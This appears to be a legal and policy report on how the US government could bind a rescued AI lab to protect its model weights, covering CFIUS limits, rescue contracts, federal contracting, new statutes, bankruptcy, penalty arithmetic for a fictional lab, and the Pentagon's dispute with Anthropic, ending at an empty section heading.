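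The agencies could ask for the same level of security abroad as at the lab's own sites. The harder problem is who controls the keys that unlock the weights. If the lab keeps them, the ally doesn't get the independence it wanted, but if the ally holds them, nobody can revoke its access to the model. The agencies could reasonably approve an older model outright and allow the newest one only in a sealed system that the lab operates inside the ally's country. Washington could also promise to suspend the service only for stated reasons and after notice. A foreign state is unlikely to accept fines or surprise inspections from American officials, so the two governments would need their own agreement.

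**A Gulf company offers a cloud lease.** The lab wants to serve customers in the Middle East from a Gulf company's data centre, and the company offers a large advance payment for a share of the revenue. The chips need an export licence because the November rule keeps licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. That licence doesn't cover who may have access to the weights, so the lab also needs approval under the first paragraph.

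The agencies should find out who would repair the machines, who else rents space in the building, and whether the hardware can protect the weights from the hardware's owner. They might require an American operator and limit the site to models that the lab has already released. They should also read the financial terms. If the lab had to repay the advance when it left, it would have a strong reason to resist an order to withdraw its model, and a lab that had just needed a rescue might not be able to pay. The approval could require that the lab be allowed to leave on security grounds without penalty. If the owner refused that term, the agencies should probably refuse the deal.

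**A subsidiary resells computing time.** The lab's subsidiary in Singapore could rent its spare chips to a local cloud company, which then rents them to its own customers, including one that belongs to a Chinese group. In a similar real case, Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

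The lab's subsidiary would be an attractive middleman, because companies with an American parent can bring chips into Singapore without the new licence. Suppose the Chinese group rented 600 H200s at each of five unconnected sites. Each site would provide about 9.5 million TPP, under the November threshold, but the group would have 3,000 chips in all. It would struggle to train one very large model across the sites, but it could still run thousands of experiments or serve a model obtained elsewhere.

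The draft clause covers this case by counting all the sites together and requiring approval for any amount of compute when the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. It also bars the cloud company from reselling unless the approval allows it, and the agencies could allow resale only if the company keeps a current list of final customers. A customer can lie about its owners, so the lab should also keep usage records and look for groups of accounts that behave like a single account. If it finds a hidden buyer, it can close the accounts the same day, but it can't recover any model the buyer has already trained and downloaded.

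## What legal authority could bind a rescued lab?

A draft clause is not binding without legal authority. CFIUS has wide powers over foreign investment, but none over a rescue funded entirely by the US government.

### Why CFIUS can't act on a purely American rescue

CFIUS can act only on a covered transaction. The statute in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists five kinds. The oldest is a merger, acquisition or takeover "by or with any foreign person that could result in foreign control" of a US business. The others are certain foreign purchases and leases of land, certain smaller foreign investments in sensitive businesses, changes in a foreign investor's rights, and deals designed to evade the law.

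If the Treasury lent an American lab $10 billion in return for shares, none of the five categories would fit, because the Treasury isn't a foreign person and no foreigner would gain any rights. Reading the definition generously wouldn't help much, because CFIUS may impose conditions only to deal with a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", and the President may block a deal only on credible evidence about the foreign person acquiring an interest.

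In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025) describes a similar gap for open-source models. Anyone can download one without a transaction, so investment controls do not apply.

Officials would therefore need another source of legal authority. Four seem realistic, and officials could combine them. The table below applies general US law to a case no court has decided.

| Route | Who signs | Who may inspect | Remedy for a breach | How the lab could challenge it |
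|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue contract | The lab, the agency providing the money and, ideally, the main shareholders | Anyone the contract names | Withheld payments, default, damages or a court order | Sue over the contract, or argue that the agency had no power to make it |
| Foreign co-investor | The lab, the investor and the CFIUS agencies | The monitoring agencies | CFIUS's fines, an injunction or a new review | Sue in the D.C. Circuit only |
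| Federal business | The lab and the agency buying its services | That agency, and DCSA for classified work | Loss of the contract or the clearance | Contest the contract terms, with little chance against a clearance decision |
| New statute | Nobody has to | The agency that Congress chooses | Whatever fines and orders Congress provides | Contest the agency's decisions or the statute itself |

### Putting the terms in the rescue contract

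Before 2007, CFIUS's agreements relied on the government's ordinary power to make contracts, which makes them a precedent for binding a rescued lab the same way. Treasury officials told GAO that the 1988 law had given the committee no power of its own to impose conditions. The companies that signed knew that the President could block their deals if they refused. In a rescue, the pressure to sign would have to come from the lab's need for the money.

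In *United States v. Tingey* (1831), the Supreme Court held that the United States can make contracts without a specific statute, as long as they fall within its powers and no law forbids them. But the Court refused to enforce the bond in that case. The Navy had required an officer to sign it to keep his post, and its terms went beyond what Congress had prescribed.

A lab's promise to guard its weights is probably on the right side of that line. It is harder to say which law allows the government to provide the money, and whether the government may take shares in return.

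The closest case concerns the insurer AIG. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG $85 billion and demanded a 79.9 percent stake. AIG's board accepted on a very tight deadline, with no room to negotiate. Starr, one of the largest shareholders, sued. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims held that no federal statute let a Federal Reserve Bank take over a company. It concluded that the government had made an "illegal exaction", a taking of money or property without legal authority, even though the board had consented. But Starr won no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worth nothing.

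In 2017, an appeals court set aside the ruling on the stake. It held that the claims belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The court therefore did not decide whether the government may demand equity for a rescue loan when no statute mentions equity.

*Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review written before the appeal, argues that the trial judge read the law too narrowly. The Federal Reserve Act allowed emergency loans subject to "such limitations, restrictions, and regulations" as the Federal Reserve Board prescribed, and the comment suggests that an equity stake could count as one of these. If so, security terms would be easier to justify than an equity stake. A rule against copying the weights is plainly a restriction on the borrower, and it protects the asset most likely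 to repay the loan.

The Federal Reserve couldn't repeat the AIG loan for a lab, because in 2010 Congress limited the Fed's emergency lending to programmes open to a broad group of borrowers and barred loans to insolvent ones.

Another candidate is the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that also contains the CFIUS statute. It allows loans and guarantees to industries that matter for national defence, but Inside Government Contracts' *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (2025) points out that it does not expressly authorise the government to own part of a private firm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former assistant secretary of defence, makes a broader criticism. It counts about 30 recent equity deals, says Congress has authorised only a handful of agencies to make such deals, and calls the administration's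 reading of the other laws potentially illegal.

Most of the act's powers were also due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years. The CFIUS section has no expiry date, as the service noted in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but that doesn't help with a rescue that CFIUS cannot review.

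A pending lawsuit over the chipmaker Intel may clarify some of this. In August 2025 the government released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and received about 10 percent of the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shareholder Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors and the department, alleging that the board had given in to extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

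Paisner filed the case in federal court in Delaware in April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December. The court may never reach the main question, because Intel has asked it to dismiss the case and a shareholder may again turn out to be the wrong person to bring it.

A rescue contract could survive even a clear loss for the government. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argues that the Intel deal looked unlawful partly because money, once granted, belongs to the recipient. A rescue avoids that objection if the lab accepts the terms before it has any right to the money. The Commerce Department seems to be moving towards this approach. In July 2026 it planned to make equity a condition of new federal funding for seven technology companies, according to Nitzberg's *Commerce Dept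 to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (2026).

Officials shouldn't expect shares alone to protect a rescued lab's weights. S&P Global reported that Intel describes the government's stake in it as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. A contract with the lab would have to specify who may enter the buildings, read the logs and question the staff.

A lab that wanted to challenge such a contract would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. The AIG case suggests the lab would struggle to prove a loss if it would have failed without the rescue. It might have a better chance if the government later sued to enforce the terms, because it could then argue that the agency never had the power to demand them. That argument is weaker the more directly each term protects the loan or the purpose for which Congress provided the money.

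### Why the contract can't simply copy CFIUS's fines

CFIUS can fine a company because the statute calls for regulations that impose civil penalties on anyone who breaks a mitigation agreement. A lender has no such power, though US contract law lets the parties agree on damages in advance. The sum must be reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, allowing for how hard the loss would be to prove, and courts won't enforce a sum meant as punishment.

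The government has lost on this point before. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs missed an inspection deadline, and the Supreme Court refused to let the government collect the sum the contract set for missing it. The eggs were ready by the time the government asked for them, so the delay could not have caused any damage.

Most breaches of a lab agreement would be like the late egg inspection. If an engineer forgets to log a visitor, or a report arrives a week late, the government usually can't show that it lost anything. A court would probably refuse to enforce a clause that charged $250 million for each breach, even though CFIUS could lawfully set a maximum fine that high for a large enough deal.

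The loss from a theft of the weights could be huge and very hard to calculate, and both are reasons to set a large sum of damages in advance. But damages compensate a party for its own loss, and the government's loss as a lender or shareholder is the fall in the value of its loan or shares. Harm to national security has no market price, and it is unclear whether a court would accept a figure for it in a loan agreement.

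It would be safer to build the incentive into the loan terms. The government could release the money in instalments, each only after an auditor had confirmed that the lab met the security terms. It could also charge a higher interest rate while a serious failing continued. On a $10 billion loan, an extra half a percentage point costs $50 million a year, which is enough for a finance chief to notice. A court could still strike down a steep increase as a disguised penalty, but lenders routinely charge riskier borrowers more, and poor security makes the lab a riskier borrower.

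Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a fine for each claim. The Supreme Court applied the act to a loan application in *United States v. Neifert-White Co.* (1968). If the lab had to certify its security before each instalment, a knowingly false certificate could make it liable under the act. The falsehood must be material to the payment, so the contract should say which security terms are essential. Honestly reporting a failure would not trigger the act, so the lab would have a good reason to be honest.

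Loan agreements usually treat a serious breach of the borrower's promises as a default, even if the borrower has made every payment. The lender can then stop lending, demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and seize any assets that secure it. That demand could bankrupt a weak lab, so the contract needs smaller steps first, such as a deadline to fix the breach or a freeze on the next instalment.

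If the government takes a lien (a lender's legal claim on a borrower's property) on the weights, it can block most sales and may take the weights after a default. The lien should cover every copy that counts as a protected asset, or the lab could pledge any copies left out to someone else.

CFIUS can ask a judge for an injunction under its own statute. As a lender, the government would have to pass the ordinary test the Supreme Court set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). It must show that the harm would be irreparable and that money would be an inadequate remedy, and the judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A leak of weights fits this test well because nobody can reverse it. The contract can state that both sides consider a leak irreparable, but this doesn't bind the judge.

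Judges are more comfortable forbidding a specific act than supervising a complicated duty for years. "Do not send the weights outside the United States without approval" is much easier to enforce than "maintain a secure network". Where possible, the contract should state its most important terms as prohibitions. It should also require notice well before any transfer.

### Adding a foreign co-investor

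CFIUS may gain jurisdiction if a foreign investor joins the rescue. Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund puts in $2 billion alongside the Treasury's $8 billion. The committee can review the investment if the fund could control the lab. The statute defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised".

The Treasury's regulations, published in the Federal Register as *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), cover a smaller stake only if it gives a foreign investor specified access, rights or involvement in decisions at a business dealing with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Access to the lab's unpublished technical information would be enough, as would a seat on its board, even as an observer.

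A lab's weights are less clearly a "critical technology" now that they are no longer on the export control list. Other technology at the lab might still bring the investment under CFIUS review, as might its records of what people type into its chatbot, if those count as sensitive personal data. But the investor's lawyer could dispute this.

A foreign fund that wants only a financial return can stay outside the CFIUS rules by asking for no board seat or technical information, or by investing as a passive partner in a fund with American managers. To bring the deal under CFIUS, officials might have to encourage the investor to take the rights they would normally worry about, even though their aim is to make the weights safer.

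The committee may also gain jurisdiction without anyone planning it. Some labs already have foreign shareholders, and a rescue often changes what each shareholder owns. If the new terms gave a foreign shareholder control or one of the listed rights, that could be a covered transaction. Officials should check this before signing, because an unexpected review could delay the rescue funding.

Once CFIUS has jurisdiction, it can use its full system of monitors, inspections and fines, and it can bind the lab as well as the investor. But its conditions can address only the risk that the investment creates. CFIUS could keep the investor's staff away from the weights and stop the lab from sending the investor technical data. It would have a much weaker basis for regulating sales to an unrelated buyer in another country.

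General security falls somewhere in between. The committee has to assess the threat, vulnerabilities and consequences related to the deal, so it could argue that a badly protected network gives the investor easier access. That argument seems reasonable for measures against insiders and people connected to the investor. A demand for defences against every foreign intelligence service would be hard to justify because a friendly fund had bought 5 percent. No published court decision sets the limit for an AI lab.

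The agreement might also end too early. The law requires officials to end or amend conditions when the threat no longer requires them, so the lab could ask for release once the fund sold its shares, even though thieves would want the weights as much as before.

The lab could bring a challenge only in the D.C. Circuit. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but the lab could still object to the procedure. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

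The CFIUS authority that comes with a foreign co-investor is therefore useful mainly for controlling that co-investor. The rescue contract can cover the other security requirements, since the CFIUS statute leaves the government's other legal powers intact.

### Conditions on federal business and classified work

The government can also bargain as a customer. Each federal contract could require the lab to meet a security level, much as RAND's federal authorisation model would. The agency buying the service would inspect the lab, and it could end the contract or, in serious cases, start proceedings to exclude the lab from federal business. The lab could protest the terms before bidding or contest a termination.

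AI labs already negotiate detailed contracts of this kind. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes one for using its models in classified settings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that the deal includes contractual safeguards and involves OpenAI employees with security clearances. But the published terms mostly restrict what the department may do with the models, for example by prohibiting domestic surveillance. OpenAI negotiated from a strong position, and a lab that needed a rescue would probably have to accept more restrictions on itself.

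Classified work gives the government firmer control. The company needs a clearance for its facilities, signs a security agreement with the Defense Department and accepts inspections by DCSA. If the government revokes the clearance, the company loses the work. It would have little chance of reversing the decision in court, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and stressed the deference such decisions deserve.

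The weakness of the clearance rules is that they exist mainly to protect the government's secrets, while a rescue agreement would protect the lab's own. A lab could run a well-defended network for the Pentagon in one building and keep its commercial weights in another, which the inspectors might have no authority to inspect. If both buildings held much the same model, a thief would target the second.

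Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it. A private lab's commercial weights don't obviously qualify. The case for classifying them would be stronger if the rescue gave the government title to the weights or formal control over who could see them, but there is no ruling on whether a lien or a large block of shares would be enough. Classification would also make it nearly impossible to sell the model to the public, which could defeat the purpose of the rescue.

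Federal business therefore works better alongside a rescue contract than in place of one, especially if the lab earns most of its revenue from consumers and could do without federal customers.

### Passing a new law

Congress could remove most of these doubts by authorising the rescue, specifying whether the government may take shares, requiring security terms and setting penalties for breaking them. Statutory duties bind the lab whether or not it signs an agreement, and Congress could apply them to every lab above a certain size.

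Congress has attached conditions to emergency money by law before. In 2008 it passed the bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. The act required most companies that sold troubled assets to the Treasury to give it warrants (rights to buy shares) or other securities, and it limited executive pay. The AIG loan, by contrast, had depended on how broadly a judge would read a few general words.

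The Defense Production Act would be a natural place for such a law. When the Council on Foreign Relations article appeared, Congress was already considering whether to give the President formal authority to take equity stakes through the Act. Lawmakers could require any AI lab that receives such an investment to sign a national security agreement. They could also add government rescues to the list of covered transactions, but much of the CFIUS statute refers to a foreign buyer, so rescues would fit badly. A separate section that borrowed the statute's monitoring and penalty terms would be simpler.

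A company can consent to inspections in a contract, but a statute can't rely on consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. AI labs would not clearly qualify. The statute should therefore let inspectors get a warrant quickly without having to show that anyone committed a crime, and the rescue contract should also include the lab's consent to inspections.

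Fines raise a similar problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to security agreements. The safer statute would have the Justice Department seek large fines in federal court, where a jury is available. This would be slower than CFIUS's own procedure.

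If Congress passed a law aimed at one named lab, the lab could argue that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. TikTok made that argument in 2024 and lost in the D.C. Circuit. Congress could avoid most of this risk by writing the law to cover any lab that accepts a rescue. The lab might also claim that limits on sharing weights violate the First Amendment, which is an unsettled question.

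If Congress changes the rules after a rescue, the lab may claim that the government has broken its promise. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators offered favourable accounting treatment to healthy institutions that took over failing ones, but Congress withdrew it in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. A rescue agreement should state clearly that the lab must obey later security laws and will not be compensated for the cost.

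Congress may not pass a statute in time, or at all. A contract is quicker, and officials could write one that switches to the statutory terms if a law passes.

### If the lab goes bankrupt anyway

The contract is weakest if the rescue fails and the lab goes bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a company reject a contract, with the judge's approval, if both sides still have significant duties under it. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other side gets a claim for damages, but it typically recovers only a fraction of that claim unless it holds collateral.

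If the government has already paid out the whole loan, it may have no significant duties left, so the agreement may not be the kind of contract that the lab can reject in bankruptcy. Even then, the lab might stop performing and leave the government with a claim for money. The government would argue that its right to a court order survives, since no payment can replace secret weights. It is unknown whether a bankruptcy court would agree in the case of an AI lab.

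Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy does not cancel rights that the lab has already handed over. The Supreme Court held this in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a case about a bankrupt company's trademark licence. Officials should therefore prefer property rights to promises about conduct. For example, they could take a lien on the weights, or have an independent custodian hold part of the encryption key so that nobody can move a usable copy without the custodian's help.

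Duties that come from public law usually survive bankruptcy better than contractual ones. When a company files for bankruptcy, its creditors must stop trying to collect, but the law makes an exception for a government enforcing its police or regulatory powers. Enforcing a national security statute would probably qualify. An agreement attached to a loan is harder to classify, because the government would be acting partly as a regulator and partly as a creditor.

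The FCC ran into trouble with this double role. NextWave, a wireless company, had agreed to pay about $4.7 billion for licences in instalments. When it went bankrupt and stopped paying, the FCC cancelled the licences. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not revoke them solely because the company had failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. Officials enforcing a lab agreement should be able to show that they are responding to a security breach rather than a missed payment.

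Congress could settle the matter with a statute that bars a bankrupt lab from rejecting its security duties and binds anyone who buys the weights to the same duties. It already makes special rules for some agreements, such as union contracts, which a bankrupt company can reject only after meeting stricter conditions.

CFIUS becomes relevant again if a foreign company bids for the failed lab. The statute requires regulations to clarify that covered transactions include those arising from a bankruptcy or a default on debt. If a foreign lender holds the lab's shares or business as collateral, taking them over after a default could also be a covered transaction, even if the original loan was not.

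The battery maker A123 Systems, which had won a federal grant of up to $249 million, went bankrupt in October 2012 and sold most of its business at auction to the Chinese company Wanxiang. CFIUS cleared the sale in January 2013. A123's work for the US military went to an American buyer. A lab's military and commercial products may rely on the same weights, in which case they couldn't be separated as neatly.

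CFIUS may also lack authority over a sale of the weights alone, because its regulations exclude purchases of assets that don't amount to a US business. A foreign company that bought the lab's staff, customers and models would clearly be buying a business, but one that bought only a copy of the weights might not be. The government could point out that the statute elsewhere refers to a foreign person acquiring an interest in a US business "or its assets", but no court has decided whether that phrase covers a sale of weights alone. Most such sales also no longer need an export licence.

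The lien would help close this gap. In a bankruptcy auction, a lender with a lien can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. A government owed $10 billion could therefore outbid most foreign buyers for the weights without spending new money, unless the judge limited its bid. If it won, the government would own the weights and could lock them away or sell them to a buyer it trusted.

The government could also provide the loan that keeps the lab running during the bankruptcy, as the Treasury did for General Motors and Chrysler in 2009. Such loans need the judge's approval, and lenders commonly use them to set a timetable for the sale and to control spending. Officials could ask for security terms in the court order approving the loan: no transfer of weights without approval, money set aside for the security staff, and a list of bidders who may inspect the technology. The lab would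 then be bound by a court order as well as a contract when a private buyer might be offering its creditors a lot of money for a copy of the weights.

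## Would the agreement hold when the government is also the rescuer?

In an ordinary CFIUS case, the government neither lends the company money nor owns its shares. In a rescue it might do both, which would change how penalties work and what officials want from the company. Suppose the Treasury has agreed to lend Larkspur, a fictional American AI lab, $50 billion in ten equal instalments and has received 20 percent of its shares. In return, Larkspur has promised to guard its weights and not to sell a copy abroad without approval. The conclusions about Larkspur are inferences from simple arithmetic and from how the government has treated AI companies so far.

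### Why Larkspur might break its promises

CFIUS writes its agreements mainly to keep a foreign owner away from the protected assets, and the company's managers usually have little to gain from helping the owner get around the restrictions.

Larkspur's own managers have a motive to breach the agreement, because they need cash and need to release their next model before a competitor does. A board of only US citizens would face the same pressure. The most likely breaches are therefore ordinary business decisions, such as postponing a security upgrade that would delay a launch, or moving weights to a foreign data centre before getting approval.

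This makes Larkspur easier to deal with than ByteDance in one respect. David Newman of the Justice Department did not expect agents of the Chinese state to fear fines, but Larkspur's managers would weigh a penalty against the money they stood to make. Officials can also reduce the temptation by lending enough and reserving part of the loan for security.

### Why fines work badly

Suppose Larkspur breaks the agreement and the government fines it $1 billion. (A contract alone probably couldn't impose such a fine, so assume that Congress has authorised it.) The fine lowers the company's value by about $1 billion, so the government's 20 percent stake loses about $200 million. The government still comes out about $800 million ahead, at the expense of the other shareholders. So if Larkspur is healthy enough to repay its loan, the objection that the government would be fining itself applies to only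 about a fifth of the fine.

If Larkspur is failing, a fine comes much closer to the government paying itself. Suppose Larkspur's assets would cover only $40 billion of what it owes the Treasury, and it has no other large creditors. Its shares are then worth almost nothing, and any fine comes out of money that would have gone towards repaying the loan. If the government fined Larkspur $1 billion, it would recover $1 billion less on the loan.

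A fine could still be worthwhile if it deterred the next breach, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a foreign company offers Larkspur $10 billion for a licence to run a copy of its best model, which the agreement forbids. If the government has a 50 percent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is half the actual one, so the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter the deal. In general, it must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. Making Larkspur give up the licence fee doesn't change the total, because the fee would count as the first $10 billion of the penalty.

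Better monitoring reduces the penalty required. A penalty above about $11 billion would be enough at a 90 percent chance of detection, but it would have to exceed $100 billion at a 10 percent chance. The largest fine in CFIUS's history was $60 million.

Larkspur couldn't pay a $20 billion fine, and its shareholders know it. Suppose their shares are worth $8 billion in total. If they turn down the licence, they keep the $8 billion. If they accept it, they have an even chance of owning a company worth $18 billion or one bankrupted by the fine, for an average of $9 billion. The forbidden deal is still slightly better for them, and raising the fine to $50 billion or $100 billion wouldn't change that, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. At these odds, no fine deters the deal if the shares are worth less than $10 billion.

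The calculation assumes that the shareholders care only about the average outcome. Cautious shareholders might refuse the gamble, but owners of a company that is about to fail are often willing to take large risks because the lender bears most of any further losses.

### Remedies that don't depend on the lab's cash

If an independent custodian holds part of the encryption key, the government can approve or refuse a sale beforehand, rather than having to detect it and collect a penalty afterwards. This is the best remedy for forbidden transfers, as long as the custodian controls every copy of the weights. It does nothing about a lab that neglects its security, and it depends on officials being willing to refuse a deal that would help repay the government's loan.

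Releasing the loan in $5 billion instalments, each conditional on a clean audit, gives Larkspur a lot to lose at first. But if the forbidden licence is worth $10 billion and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the threat of withholding the rest of the loan deters Larkspur only while more than $20 billion has yet to be released. After the sixth instalment, only $20 billion remains, and the threat weakens with each further payment. This calculation also overstates the deterrent, because Larkspur has to repay the loan, so losing an instalment costs it less than the full amount unless it would collapse without the money.

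The government may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Once it has lent $30 billion, withholding the next $5 billion could bankrupt Larkspur and put the $30 billion at risk, so Larkspur's managers might reasonably expect officials to pay. A more believable threat would be a partial freeze, in which the government withheld money for new chips but kept paying for salaries, electricity and security staff.

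An independent party holds money in escrow until the conditions for releasing it are met. Larkspur might deposit $2 billion and lose some of it for each serious lapse. The money would at least be there to collect, though a court could refuse to enforce a deduction that looked like a punishment. But to deter the $10 billion licence, the account would need more than $20 billion, which is over two-fifths of the loan, and Larkspur borrowed that money to spend it.

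An escrow account might be more useful for incoming money. The agreement could require all large foreign payments to go into an account that Larkspur can't draw on until the monitoring agencies confirm they approved the sale. The forbidden licence would then earn Larkspur nothing unless it hid the payment, perhaps by accepting free computing time abroad instead of cash.

Personal penalties can be much smaller than company penalties and still deter, because the people who approve a forbidden deal receive only a small part of the proceeds. If Larkspur's chief executive owns 2 percent of the company, the licence adds about $200 million to the value of her shares. A personal loss of more than $400 million would deter her, while deterring the company would take a loss of more than $20 billion. Taking away her shares wouldn't be quite enough, for the same reason that bankrupting Larkspur isn't.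 But she could also have to repay past bonuses, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by prison.

Capable people may refuse to run a failing lab if an honest mistake could ruin them, and those who accept may hide problems. It would therefore make sense to limit personal liability to people who knowingly approve a forbidden transfer or sign a false security report, and to exempt anyone who promptly reports a failure.

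For Larkspur, a custodian and personal liability would together provide most of the protection against illegal sales. Staged payments are better suited to security upgrades with a completion date, which an auditor can check before each payment.

### What the government wants from the lab

All of these remedies depend on the government wanting to enforce the agreement. But it also wants its $50 billion back, and several of its agencies may want to use Larkspur's models. These aims would often conflict.

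| Decision | The Treasury, as lender | The Pentagon, as customer | The monitoring agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company offers $6 billion to host the weights abroad | Accept, because the income helps repay the loan | Accept, if its own service doesn't suffer | Refuse, or insist on strict conditions |
| Fixing a security flaw would delay a new model by three months | Release the model and fix the flaw later | Get the model now | Wait |
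| Inspectors find a serious breach after $30 billion has gone out | Keep lending to protect the $30 billion | Keep the service running | Freeze the next instalment |

In the first two cases, the lender and Larkspur's managers want the same thing. In a CFIUS case, a foreign investor's interests rarely match the government's so closely.

The lender's interests can favor security, because stolen weights are poor collateral and a competitor that obtained them could take Larkspur's customers. The monitoring agency also has a reason to keep the lab solvent, since the weights could end up in a bankruptcy auction if it failed. But a theft might not reduce Larkspur's revenue for years, while refusing a deal reduces it immediately.

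Export policy already has a similar problem. Democrats in Congress have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, including a plan for the government to take a cut of Nvidia's sales there, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A department that decides whether a sale is safe shouldn't also raise money from it. With Larkspur, the government would have that conflict of interest every time it reviewed a large foreign deal.

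### Would a separate monitor help?

The CFIUS model needs changing for a rescue, because the Treasury, which has named itself a monitoring agency for every new agreement since 2019, would probably also be the lender. The Pentagon would be a doubtful replacement if it used the lab's models, and so would the Commerce Department, because it promotes AI exports. The Justice Department, which already leads Team Telecom, seems to have the fewest conflicts.

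Finding technical help without a conflict of interest would be harder. The National Security Agency, the obvious choice to lead a red team, reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency that relies on a model may hesitate to report a flaw that could take it out of service. But the agency also has a strong interest in the model being secure, so it could still run the tests and let the Justice Department decide what to do about the results.

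Separating control of the loan from security certification would help most with routine disagreements. The Treasury couldn't release an instalment until the Justice Department had certified that Larkspur met its security terms, and it couldn't quietly excuse a breach to protect the loan. If the two departments disagreed, someone would have to settle the matter, preferably in a written decision copied to Congress.

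But both departments answer to the President, so separating them gives little protection against a decision by him. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent agency, refused a request to use Claude. The following Monday, the Treasury announced that it was ending its use "at the direction of" the President. A monitor in the Justice Department would have found it just as hard to take a different view.

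### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The President's order, which came from a contract dispute, is the best recent evidence of how officials might use security powers against an AI lab that refuses their requests.

The Pentagon had been using Claude for some time. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

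On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its models without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

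Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same official had just called the company a security threat in a memo.

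Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. The results conflict.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo. The government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into a model after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust the company.

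On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its ruling differs from Judge Lin's partly because the cases involve different laws. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

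The majority held that the second law doesn't require bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure contractors.

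The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court concluded that they had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term they considered essential, which doesn't violate the First Amendment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the September ruling stood.

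### The government's argument

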